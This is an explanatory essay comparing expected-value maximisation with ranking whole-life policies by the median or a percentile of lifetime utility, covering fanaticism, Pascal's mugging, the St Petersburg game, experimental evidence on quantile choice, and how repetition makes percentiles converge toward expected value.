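# Judging decisions by the median or a percentile of lifetime utility instead of expected value

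## Expected value and the problem of tiny probabilities

The standard rule in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. The agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. A well-known problem with this rule is that, if there is no limit to how good a result can be, an agent who follows it will give up almost anything for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. One proposed remedy keeps the probabilities and values but does not average them. The agent orders all the ways its life could go under a given plan from worst to best, and judges the plan by the result at a fixed point in that order, such as the halfway point, or median.

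### Averages and percentiles

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and lifetime utility is the total at the end of the agent's life or planning horizon. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in every situation the agent may meet. Part of a policy might be to insure the house every year and never buy a lottery ticket. Because lifetime utility also depends on luck, a policy determines only an outcome distribution, which consists of the possible lifetime utilities and the probability of each.

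Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's *Expected Utility Maximization* sets out three steps for maximising expected value. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, assigns utilities to them, and picks the action with the highest sum of utility times probability. If an action's outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected value is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ….

A percentile picks out a position in the distribution. For any number τ between 0 and 1, the τ-percentile (statisticians also say quantile) is the smallest utility z for which the chance of ending at z or below is at least τ. The median is the case τ = 0.5, and the 5th percentile is the case τ = 0.05. Take a small invented gamble with four possible results:

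| Utility | Probability | Chance of this much or less | Utility × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10% | 10% | −5 |
| 10 | 60% | 70% | 6 |
| 20 | 25% | 95% | 5 |
| 200 | 5% | 100% | 10 |

The last column adds up to an expected value of 16. The median is 10, since the chance of ending at −50 is only 10% and the chance of ending at 10 or below is 70%. The 5th percentile is −50, because the chance of that result is more than 5%. The agent has a 70% chance of receiving less than the expected value, most of which comes from the 5% chance of 200. If the top prize rises from 200 to 2 million, the expected value rises to 100,006, while the median and the 5th percentile don't change.

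### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The usual argument for weighting utilities by their probabilities is that doing so leads to better results in the long run. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian defend the rule but concede that this argument does not cover every case. Some choices come only once. In others, repeated attempts succeed or fail together. For example, if a medicine has a 1% chance of working against a new strain of a disease, and works either for everyone or for no one, a donor who funds it repeatedly may never save anybody.

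A different kind of support comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and it uses four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
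- Continuity: for any best, middle and worst option, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: a preference between two gambles survives when the agent mixes both, in equal proportion, with the same third gamble. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds, so Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, describe the axioms as necessary and sufficient. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) uses the proof language Lean 4 to verify by computer that these utilities exist and are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

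If the number of outcomes is finite, the theorem's utilities can be constructed by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, each intermediate outcome is as good to the agent as some gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, so its utility is p. These utilities are derived from the agent's preferences, and the procedure itself doesn't determine whether a thousandth happy year adds as much utility as the first.

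Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, distinguishes expected value theory from expected utility theory. In this usage, value is how good an outcome is, and utility can be any increasing function of value, including one that has an upper limit. The two theories agree when utility is proportional to value. The puzzles below arise for an agent whose utility is unbounded, meaning that for any outcome and any factor, another outcome is better by at least that factor.

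### Fanaticism

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* starts with a choice between charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so it saves ten lives in expectation, and many people can accept that B is the better choice. Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, which is also ten lives in expectation. Continuing in this way leads to Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ lives and the same expectation. Yet a donor who picks Z over A lets a person die and almost certainly saves nobody.

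Fanaticism is the general principle behind such choices. For any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability, with nothing otherwise, is better than the sure good. The size of the prize may depend on both the sure good and the probability, so fanaticism does not imply that every long shot is worth taking.

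Wilkinson adds that the differences in value between the outcomes are what matter. The "nothing" in the definition could be a world with billions of happy lives, as long as the sure option is modestly better and the jackpot enormously better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same principle "recklessness". Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the corresponding principle for losses "negative fanaticism". Under this principle, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss is so bad that it is better to suffer the smaller loss for sure than to face that probability of the larger one.

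An expected-value maximiser with unbounded utility must be fanatical, and Beckstead and Thomas give a short proof. Let the sure good be worth x and let the probability be p. Because utility is unbounded, some prize is worth more than x/p, and a chance p of that prize has an expected value greater than x. If p is one in a trillion, a prize worth slightly more than a trillion times the sure good is enough. The argument fails if utility is bounded. Suppose that no outcome is worth more than a million times the sure good. Then no prize offered with a probability of one in a million or less can have a higher expected value than the sure good. An expected-value maximiser is therefore fanatical if and only if its utility is unbounded.

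Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, arguing that denying it has worse consequences. He grants that the principle is strongly counterintuitive and that few philosophers defend it.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem and illustrated it with a story in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, about 7.6 trillion layers tall. 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large to describe in this way.

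Yudkowsky argues that the threat's improbability does not offset its stakes, because the probability falls far more slowly than the number of threatened victims grows. Solomonoff induction, one formal version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Magic powers need a long program, so they start out extremely improbable. But a very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so raising the number of victims from a thousand to 3↑↑↑↑3 barely lowers the probability further. The possibility that the stranger would instead kill the people after taking the money cancels the threat only if the two are exactly equally probable, since any difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh every ordinary consideration. Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that calculated this way and lacked the human instinct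 to dismiss the stranger's threat.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, recast the threat as an offer and put numbers on it. The victim is Blaise Pascal, whose utility is the number of happy days in his life, with no upper bound and no aversion to risk. The mugger has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he first promises to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal resists because the larger the promised sum, the less he believes he will receive it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers to grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion.

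Pascal's answer commits him to a probability that no longer depends on the size of the promise, so the mugger can win by promising enough. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day. At the probability he gave, a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the exchange even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If the mugger had asked for something worth a thousand or a million happy days, he would only have had to multiply the promise accordingly.

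To refuse the mugger while still maximising an unbounded expected value, Pascal would have to keep lowering his confidence at least in proportion to the size of the promise, however large it became. Otherwise, for any amount the mugger asked for, some promise would be large enough to make Pascal hand it over. Perhaps a person could have good reason to doubt muggers that much, but it is much harder to see why they should doubt every conceivable source of enormous payoffs to the same degree.

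The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice. Many objections to the wager concern the infinite reward. The best known, which Yudkowsky mentions, is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if each offers an infinite reward, the infinities arguably cancel. Some people doubt that infinite values make sense at all. Bostrom's Pascal raises this doubt, and the mugger replies that his powers are "strictly finite". Unbounded utility is enough for the mugging. This is a weaker assumption than infinite utility, because every possible reward can be finite as long as there is no largest one.

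### The St Petersburg game

A sceptic can still blame the mugging on Pascal's beliefs about the mugger, but that objection doesn't apply to an older puzzle, whose probabilities come from a fair coin. The player flips the coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Prize | Prize × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
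| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

Every row adds 1 to the expected value and there are infinitely many rows, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. An expected-value maximiser should therefore pay any finite fee to play once. If the fee is a million units, the player profits only if the first 19 flips all land tails, which has a chance of 1 in 524,288.

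The same result holds without an infinite sum. If the house ends the game and pays nothing when the first N flips produce no heads, the game has finitely many outcomes and an expected value of exactly N. A maximiser will therefore pay a million units for a version that stops after a million and one flips, even though the chance of ending up ahead is just as poor as before.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and the puzzle takes its name from the St Petersburg academy's journal, which published Daniel Bernoulli's analysis in 1738. The original prizes were money, and according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), few people would pay more than about 20 dollars to play. Daniel Bernoulli's explanation was that extra money matters less the more one has, an idea Gabriel Cramer had anticipated in 1728. If utility is the logarithm of the payout in dollars,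 the game is worth the same as a certain 4 dollars.

That solves the monetary game but not the deeper problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Karl Menger saw in 1934 that large enough prizes can make up for the declining usefulness of money. The modern version pays directly in utility, as in the table, and only a ceiling on utility stops the prizes from growing.

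Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank could cover every possible prize. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have a good reply, which is that a player who thinks there is any chance, however small, that the offer is genuine still faces an infinite expected value, since a positive fraction of infinity is infinite. As in Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability that an implausible offer is genuine then determines the choice.

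An infinite expectation is also a poor guide to choice. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that the game has the same expected value as a 50% chance of playing it, and as a version with every prize doubled, though the three are plainly not equally good. Infinite expectations also violate the continuity axiom. No mixture of the game and a sure 1 unit is as good as a sure 2 units, because any chance of playing makes the mixture infinitely valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require bounded utility, but this follows only if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. An agent who considers only gambles with finitely many outcomes can satisfy all four axioms, have unbounded utility, and still give up a million units for the shortened game.

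Russell notes two broad ways to resist. The first is to deny that anything is good enough to justify such sacrifices, which amounts to putting a ceiling on value. The second is to accept that some outcomes are that good but deny that a tiny chance of them counts in proportion to its size. This second response casts doubt on averaging itself. The St Petersburg game has an infinite average prize but a median prize of 2, and Charity Z saves ten lives on average but will almost certainly save none. An agent has only one life, and so gets only one draw from the distribution that its policy produces, which raises the question of whether the average is the right number by which to judge that distribution.

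## The proposal to rank policies by a percentile of lifetime utility

Under the percentile rule, an agent fixes a number τ between 0 and 1 and then takes four steps:

1. List the policies it could follow.
2. Work out the distribution of lifetime utility that each policy would produce.
3. Read off the τ-percentile of each distribution.
4. Adopt the policy whose τ-percentile is highest.

Under any policy, the agent has at least a 1 − τ chance of getting a lifetime utility at or above that policy's τ-percentile. So an agent that maximises the median has at least a 50% chance of reaching the median of its chosen policy, and one that maximises the 5th percentile has at least a 95% chance of reaching that percentile.

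Take an invented agent whose life contains only two uncertain events. It will receive the same offer twice, and will learn the first result before it answers the second offer. Each time it has a 40% chance of gaining 10 units of utility and a 60% chance of losing 1, and the two results are independent. Here are four of its possible policies:

| Policy | Lifetime utility (probability) | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Expected value |
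|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | −1 (60%), 10 (40%) | −1 | −1 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Accept the first, and the second only after a loss | −2 (36%), 9 (24%), 10 (40%) | −2 | 9 | 10 | 5.44 |
| Accept both | −2 (36%), 9 (48%), 20 (16%) | −2 | 9 | 20 | 6.8 |

An agent that ranks policies by the 25th percentile refuses both offers, because every other policy carries more than a 25% chance of a loss. At the 90th percentile it accepts both, as an expected-value maximiser would. At the median the last two policies tie, although their distributions differ a good deal, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

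### What to score, over what period, and at which percentile

The agent in the example would do worse if it scored each offer separately. Each offer alone has a median of −1, against 0 for refusing, so the agent would refuse both and end its life at 0, although accepting both has a median of 9. An expected-value maximiser doesn't face this problem because expected values add up across gambles, but medians don't, so the rule scores whole policies. The agent must also stick to the policy it picks. If it recalculated after losing the first gamble, it would stop at −1, because taking the second would give a median total of −2.

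The horizon, the date at which the agent totals its utility, matters for the same reason. This agent refuses with a horizon of one offer and accepts with a horizon of two. The end of the agent's life is a natural horizon for Bostrom's Pascal, who values only his own happy days. It is less natural for someone who cares what happens to other people afterwards, and the four steps do not determine which horizon to use.

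The proposal also requires choosing a percentile. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (Nguyen 2026) describes low percentiles as expressing a concern with losses, middle ones with typical performance, and high ones with possible gains. Some industries already have conventions for which percentiles to use. Banks report "value at risk", which is usually the 1st or 5th percentile of an investment's payoff. Oil and gas companies look at the output that a well has a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of exceeding. But these conventions are for judging single investments and wells, so they offer little guidance on which percentile of lifetime utility to use.

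The choice of τ also determines how much risk the agent will take. In the table, accepting both offers brings a 36% chance of a loss, so an agent prefers accepting both to refusing both if its τ is above 0.36, and prefers refusing both otherwise. More generally, suppose one gamble is more spread out than another, with worse results below some percentile and better results above it. Agents with τ below that percentile choose the safer gamble, and agents with τ above it choose the riskier one.

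### Manski's quantile utility

The economist Charles Manski introduced both the general rule and this account of risk. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986), a working paper published under the same title in 1988, he proposed that an agent might maximise a fixed quantile of the distribution of utility, and remarked that nobody seemed to have suggested this before. He wanted a theory of choice that needs only a ranking of outcomes, without numbers for how much better one is than another. The rule can also rank options whose utility has no finite average, such as the St Petersburg game, because every distribution has a finite percentile.

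Manski also interpreted τ in terms of prediction. Suppose the agent must forecast its utility with a single number and is penalized in proportion to its error. If the penalty per unit of error is the same for forecasts that are too high and too low, the best forecast is the median. If the penalty is 19 times as large for forecasts that are too high, the best forecast is the 5th percentile. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the error, the best forecast is the average, and distant outcomes influence it much more.

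In one of his examples, a searcher decides in advance how many offers to pay for and then keeps the best. The best of n independent offers falls below a given level only if all n do, so its median is the level that a single offer falls below with probability 0.5^(1/n). Suppose that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and cost 5 each. Three offers give a median of 79.4 − 15 = 64.4, two give 60.7 and four give 64.1, so a median maximiser buys three. The average is often much harder to calculate than the median, but expected utility is easier to calculate for gambles nested inside other gambles.

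Manski did not think the rule superior to expected utility or offer it as a better description of behaviour, and he saw no compelling theoretical reason to single out the median. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2025) describes a small literature that followed, including a set of axioms for the rule that Marzena Rostek published in 2010. The paper applies the same mathematics to a population, ranking health policies by the utility of the person at a chosen percentile.

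### From single choices to whole lives

The version that concerns whole lives comes from online discussions, where its proponents offered it as a response to Pascal's mugging. In *A plan for Pascal's mugging?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2012, yttrium (2012) suggested that an agent compare "decision algorithms" instead of the results of single actions. For each algorithm X, the agent supposes that everyone who runs the same thinking procedure uses X, and works out its own 50th-percentile utility at the end of its life. It then adopts the X for which this utility is highest.

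yttrium included the word "everyone" so that agents of the same type would cooperate in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. An algorithm that could compute anything would send the agent's reasoning into an endless loop, so yttrium defined the algorithm as a policy, meaning a huge table that lists many possible situations and the response to each.

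yttrium expected this agent to turn the mugger away. The chance of living in a world where such muggers carry out their threats is small, so the threatened torture hardly affects the middle of the distribution, where the loss of five dollars counts for more. For gambles with moderate odds that the agent expects to meet many times, yttrium thought it would choose just as an expected-value maximiser does.

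The first commenter, APMason, objected with a gamble that has a 49% chance of gaining a million units and a 51% chance of losing 5. The median outcome is a loss, yet most people would badly want to accept. yttrium replied that the agent must look at the median of its lifetime utility, which answers the objection better than it may first appear to. Suppose the million exceeds everything else the agent could ever gain, and the gamble is independent of the rest of its life. If the agent accepts, the winning lives fill the top 49% of the distribution, and the losing lives fill the bottom 51%, in the same order as before but each 5 units worse. The new median lies 50/51 of the way up the losing lives, so it equals about the 98th percentile of the old distribution, less 5 units. The agent therefore accepts if its old 98th percentile was more than 5 units above its old median, which would be true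 for almost anyone whose future is uncertain.

Another commenter, CuSithBell, found a case that this reply does not cover. Someone who is about to die can stay put or go for help, which is uncomfortable but gives a one in three chance of survival. The median outcome is death either way, and going for help adds discomfort, so a median maximiser stays put. Uncertainty about smaller matters can't change this choice, because survival matters more than everything else at stake. I can't see how staying put is sensible.

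CuSithBell also asked why the cutoff should be 50%. yttrium had wanted to play a lottery that cost 1 unit and gave a one in a million chance of winning 10 million, provided there were enough plays. For a median maximiser, "enough" means about 693,000, when at least one win becomes more likely than not. yttrium gave no reason for choosing the 50% cutoff. Carl Shulman asked why one would not simply use a bounded utility function, which also gives little weight to tiny chances of immense payoffs and avoids APMason's problem.

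### Later versions of the proposal

The blog post *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* (2013) takes the rule from statistics, where researchers often prefer medians to averages because a few extreme values can distort an average. The post accepts the objection that a median maximiser will earn a lower average utility, but replies that this is a failing only if the average is the right standard, and that an average maximiser does badly when judged by the median.

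A reader of the post objected that the procedure was backwards. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, utilities are the numbers whose average reproduces the agent's preferences between gambles, so it makes little sense to derive those numbers and then take their median. The blogger replied that one can instead start with a ranking of definite outcomes and then ask how to extend it to gambles, and that the average and the median are two possible answers. This seems right, but a defender of the percentile rule then has to say where the ranking comes from without appealing to the theorem.

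Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, wrote that a median maximiser "will expect to win", while a mean maximiser "will win in expectation". The donor who picks Charity Z saves ten lives in expectation but can expect to save none. Armstrong's agent makes a single "ultra-choice" among all the policies it could follow for its whole life, and picks the one with the best median. He argued that the independence axiom does not apply to this agent because it chooses only once. He also thought the approach had a practical advantage, because a median maximiser needs preferences only about situations it is likely to meet, whereas someone who constructs a utility function must settle obscure trade-offs between hypothetical gambles.

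In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter (2015) attacked the usual rule more directly, arguing that the long-run case for averaging holds only as the number of bets approaches infinity. Since real agents make finitely many bets, Houshalter argued that they should prefer the method that does best most often, which Houshalter took to be maximising the median. Scoring decisions one at a time could make the agent inconsistent, so Houshalter also had the agent choose a policy.

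Both parts of this argument have a gap. Commenters pointed out that the modern case for expected utility rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which don't mention repeated bets, so the appeal to finite lives doesn't refute that case. Houshalter responded by rejecting the independence axiom. Also, a policy with a higher median can do worse than another policy most of the time. Suppose one policy yields 0 with probability 49% and 2 with probability 51%, while another, independent of it, yields 1 with probability 51% and 3 with probability 49%. The first has a median of 2 and the second a median of 1, but the second does better about 74% of the time.

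Houshalter called the median "just a first attempt" and suggested more generally that an agent has two functions, one that scores outcomes and another that scores whole distributions of those scores. Expected value and the median are two of many choices for the second function, and Houshalter thought none was uniquely correct.

### Whether people choose by percentiles

yttrium guessed that people refuse muggers because they imagine the typical result of paying and of refusing, and Houshalter wanted a rule that fits how people behave. There is some experimental evidence on this. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, had people bid real money for a St Petersburg gamble, and the bids were typically below twice the smallest payoff. Half the time the game pays the smallest prize and half the time at least double that, so any amount between the two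 divides the results evenly. The bids therefore fit the idea that people estimate a median. They also fit an expected-utility maximiser with a strong enough aversion to risk.

*Do people maximize quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test, in which a percentile model beat expected utility for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the measure. The working-paper version (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020), which gives a range of 30% to 50%, describes the design. The participants were 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Each made 242 choices between a safer lottery paying $6 or $10 and a riskier one paying $2 or a larger prize. The probabilities varied in steps of 10 percentage points. The larger prize was $16 in half the choices and $24 in the other half. Raising it from $16 to $24 should make the riskier lottery more attractive to an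 expected-utility maximiser, but should not affect someone who looks only at a percentile, because the order of the four prizes stays the same.

The researchers estimated a percentile for each participant. The average was 0.42, and about 80% of the estimates lay between 0.3 and 0.6. Treating the whole group as one person gave an estimate of 0.35. For comparison, they fitted an expected-utility model in which utility is the payoff raised to some power, so each model had one adjustable number. In the working paper, the percentile model predicted more choices correctly than the expected-utility model for 19 to 25 of the 61 students, depending on how the researchers converted its probabilities into predictions. But the average difference in accuracy between the models was only about one percentage point, so sorting people into two types probably exaggerates how differently they behaved.

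In the second part, the students chose a rule for a computer to apply on their behalf. In each of eight rounds they picked from six rules. Three maximised an average (of earnings, of their square root or of their square), and three maximised the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile. Between 38% and 56% of students chose a percentile rule in each round. Nineteen students chose one in at least five of the eight rounds, while 29 chose an average that often. The most popular rules were those that maximised average earnings and the median. This part seems more telling because no statistical model is needed to infer what the students were trying to do.

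Results for investment choices were more mixed. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on portfolio selection*, asked 71 Arizona students to divide 100 tokens between two assets in each of 90 tasks. The average estimated percentile was 0.32. The rival mean-variance model, in which an investor weighs the average return against its variance, described most students better, but the percentile model did better when the researchers compared the two task by task. It tended to do well when one asset was plainly better and less well when the difference was hard to see.

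The students departed from the percentile model in tasks with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose the risky asset pays anything from $0 to $20 with equal likelihood. Its 32nd percentile is $6.40, so someone who maximises that percentile should put everything into the risky asset when the sure payoff is below $6.40, and everything into the safe one when it is above. The students shifted their tokens more gradually as the sure payoff rose.

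Neither experiment tested the lifetime rule. The lotteries in the first had no probabilities between 0 and 10%, and both the students and the computer judged each gamble separately, which yttrium, Armstrong and Houshalter all wanted to avoid. Someone who judges each $10 gamble by its median will turn down many that a lifetime median maximiser would accept. The results also don't show that choosing by percentiles is rational, since people may use a rule because it is easy to apply, even where it gives them poor results.

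## Repeated gambles and when the percentile agrees with expected value

yttrium expected a median maximiser to choose like an expected-value maximiser when it meets gambles with moderate odds many times. For gambles whose payoffs add up, that is correct under a few conditions. For gambles that compound, so that each result multiplies what the agent already has, it is wrong.

### Gambles whose payoffs add up

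In the comments on *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong worked through a deal in which the agent pays q and receives 1 with probability p. Suppose q is 0.2 and p is 30%. A single deal has an expected value of 0.1 but a median of −0.2, so a median maximiser refuses it. If it can take two independent deals, its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The median outcome is then one win, worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent takes both.

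As the number of deals rises further, the expected total climbs steadily while the median jumps about:

| Deals taken | Median number of wins | Median total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An agent that must choose in advance how many deals to take accepts only two if five are offered, and nineteen if twenty are offered. The number it accepts jumps because wins come in whole numbers. But the median number of wins is always within one of the average, so the disagreement with expected value stays small. Armstrong's general result is that when p exceeds q, a median maximiser turns down at most 1/(p − q) deals, which is ten here, however many are offered. By turning them down, it gives up less than 1 unit of expected value in total.

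He also gave a bound that holds for any distribution with a mean. The median and the mean differ by at most the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the outcomes from the mean. The mean absolute deviation is no larger than the standard deviation, σ, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The proof of the bound has two steps. First, the gap between the mean and the median is at most the average distance of the outcomes from the median, because distances in opposite directions partly cancel in the gap but not in the average distance. Second, no point has a smaller average distance from the outcomes than the median, which is why Manski could call it the best forecast when the penalty is proportional to the error. The gap is therefore also at most the average distance from the mean.

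If an agent plays n independent copies of a gamble with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n. A distribution's median is always within one standard deviation of its mean, so the gap between the total's median and mean is at most σ/√n per play. After 10,000 plays, it is at most a hundredth of σ per play.

For other percentiles, the central limit theorem gives a useful approximation. The total of many independent plays is roughly normal (bell-shaped), so its τ-percentile is about

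nμ + z√n·σ,

where z is the τ-percentile of the standard normal distribution: 0 for the median, −1.645 for the 5th percentile and 1.645 for the 95th. The first term grows faster than the second, so the mean eventually dominates, though this may take a while. Take a gamble with μ = 1 and σ = 10. The 5th percentile of the total first falls, reaching about −68 after 68 plays, and turns positive only at about 271 plays. An agent that maximises the 5th percentile would refuse a package of 200 plays and accept one of 300. At the 1st percentile it would need about 542. If nothing is known about the shape of the gamble except its mean and standard deviation, a more cautious inequality, Cantelli's, guarantees that the 5th percentile isn't negative from 1,900 plays on.

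High percentiles produce the opposite error. If μ is −1 instead of 1, the 95th percentile of the total is positive for about the first 270 plays, and an agent that maximises it will accept 68 plays of a losing game.

With enough plays, the agent prefers the gamble with the higher mean at every percentile. The number of plays needed depends on the difference between the means relative to the spreads. If the means are equal, more plays never make the agent indifferent, because the difference z√n·σ keeps growing, even though it shrinks relative to the total.

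### Where repetition does not help

The approximation relies on the plays being independent, and even slight correlation between them matters a great deal. If every pair of plays has correlation ρ, then for large n the standard deviation of the total is close to nσ√ρ, which grows as fast as the mean. With μ = 1 and σ = 10, a correlation of 1% makes the standard deviation about as large as the mean. If the total is still roughly normal, its 5th percentile then stays negative however many plays there are, as it does for any correlation above about 0.4%. A medicine that works either for everyone or for no one is the extreme case, since a thousand doses of it amount to one gamble.

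One gamble may also be larger than all the others together. A life might contain a thousand small gambles whose total has a standard deviation of 316, and one offer to pay 2,000 for a 30% chance of 10,000. The offer is Armstrong's deal multiplied by 10,000 and has an expected value of 1,000. Accepting it lowers median lifetime utility by about 1,800, so the median maximiser refuses, and the small gambles barely affect the decision. The same difficulty arises with an event too rare to recur in a lifetime.

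One commenter raised the problem of heavy tails, meaning extreme results that are too common for the standard deviation to be finite. Armstrong replied that the bound needs only a finite mean absolute deviation. That is true, but the mean absolute deviation of the total may then grow much faster than √n, and convergence takes correspondingly longer. For the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean, repetition does not help, because the average of a million draws has the same distribution as a single draw. The St Petersburg game lies in between. Over n plays, the median total per play grows roughly as log₂ n, so a median maximiser would pay something over 10 units a play for a thousand plays and over 20 for a million. This price rises without limit as n grows, because the expected value is infinite.

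Armstrong's critics also asked why anybody should bother with medians if the best defence of them is that they approximate expected value. Armstrong answered that the interesting cases are the rare or extreme ones, where the approximation fails. This is a fair answer, but it means that the convergence result can't support the median's verdict in those cases. Critics also objected that the argument assumes lifetime utility is a sum of separate contributions from each decision, whereas real decisions interact. Armstrong said he did not know whether interactions would help or hurt. Compounding is one such interaction, and it makes the median and the mean diverge.

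### The long-run defence of expected value

The same mathematics underlies the oldest argument for expected value. By the law of large numbers, if one gamble has a higher mean than another, it will almost certainly produce the higher total over enough independent plays. So a gambler who always chooses the gamble with the higher mean will end up with more in the long run.

This argument establishes a high probability of being ahead, which is what someone who judges policies by percentiles cares about. It shows that with enough independent plays whose payoffs add up, the policy with the highest expected value also has the highest median, the highest 5th percentile and so on. So it supports expected value in cases where the percentile rule already agrees, and it doesn't apply to Pascal's single encounter with the mugger.

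The economist Paul Samuelson thought that the appeal to the long run was a mistake even for people who maximise an expectation. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he recalled offering some lunch colleagues a bet on one coin toss, in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One declined, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson called this a "fallacy of large numbers".

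Under the percentile rule, the colleague was right. A single toss has a 50% chance of losing $100, so its median is −$100. A hundred tosses have a median of $5,000 and a 5th percentile of $2,600, and the chance of an overall loss is about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson objected that the colleague claimed to maximise expected utility. Someone who does that must also weigh the improbable loss, which can reach $10,000.

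His theorem is that an expected-utility maximiser that would refuse one bet at every level of wealth it might reach must also refuse any series of them. If the agent has agreed to two tosses and seen the result of the first, then by assumption it would rather not make the second, whatever its wealth now is. So two tosses are worse than one, which is already worse than none, and the same reasoning extends to a hundred. The argument is simpler when payoffs are measured in utility. Each toss then has negative expected utility, and adding negative numbers never gives a positive one. An expected-value maximiser whose payoffs are in utility therefore gives the same verdict on one play as on a million.

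The condition that the agent would refuse the bet at every level of wealth is strong, and Samuelson warned against stretching the theorem beyond it. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets can be consistent with expected utility. According to Whelan (2024) in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Ross's conditions require that utility can rise without limit but fall only so far. Whelan considered people who become more willing to take a bet of a given size as they grow richer, as economists usually assume, and found that they often find a longer series harder to accept. If utility is −1 divided by wealth, someone needs $401 in wealth to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it eleven times.

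After 99 tosses, the colleague would face a single toss, which he had said he would refuse. If he expects to refuse it, the 99th toss becomes the last, so he would refuse that one too, and the same reasoning leads him to refuse every toss. Samuelson ruled this out by holding the bettor to the full contract. A percentile maximiser has the same problem and needs some way to bind itself to the whole policy, or it will lose the benefit of repetition.

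Samuelson also examined the rule that seems to lie behind the colleague's remark, choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. This rule can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which the percentile rule avoids by giving each option a single number. His other example is a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. Both this rule and the median rule would accept the bet, since winning is more likely than losing and the median outcome is a gain of a million, but few people who could afford it would take it.

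Samuelson pointed out that insurance provides safety by dividing risk among more owners. An insurer who doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. The colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. The median gain is then $50, and the largest possible loss is $100, as it was for the single toss he refused. Samuelson thought that dividing the stakes in this way could persuade any expected-utility maximiser to bet, because over a small enough range an extra dollar is worth practically the same whether the agent wins or loses.

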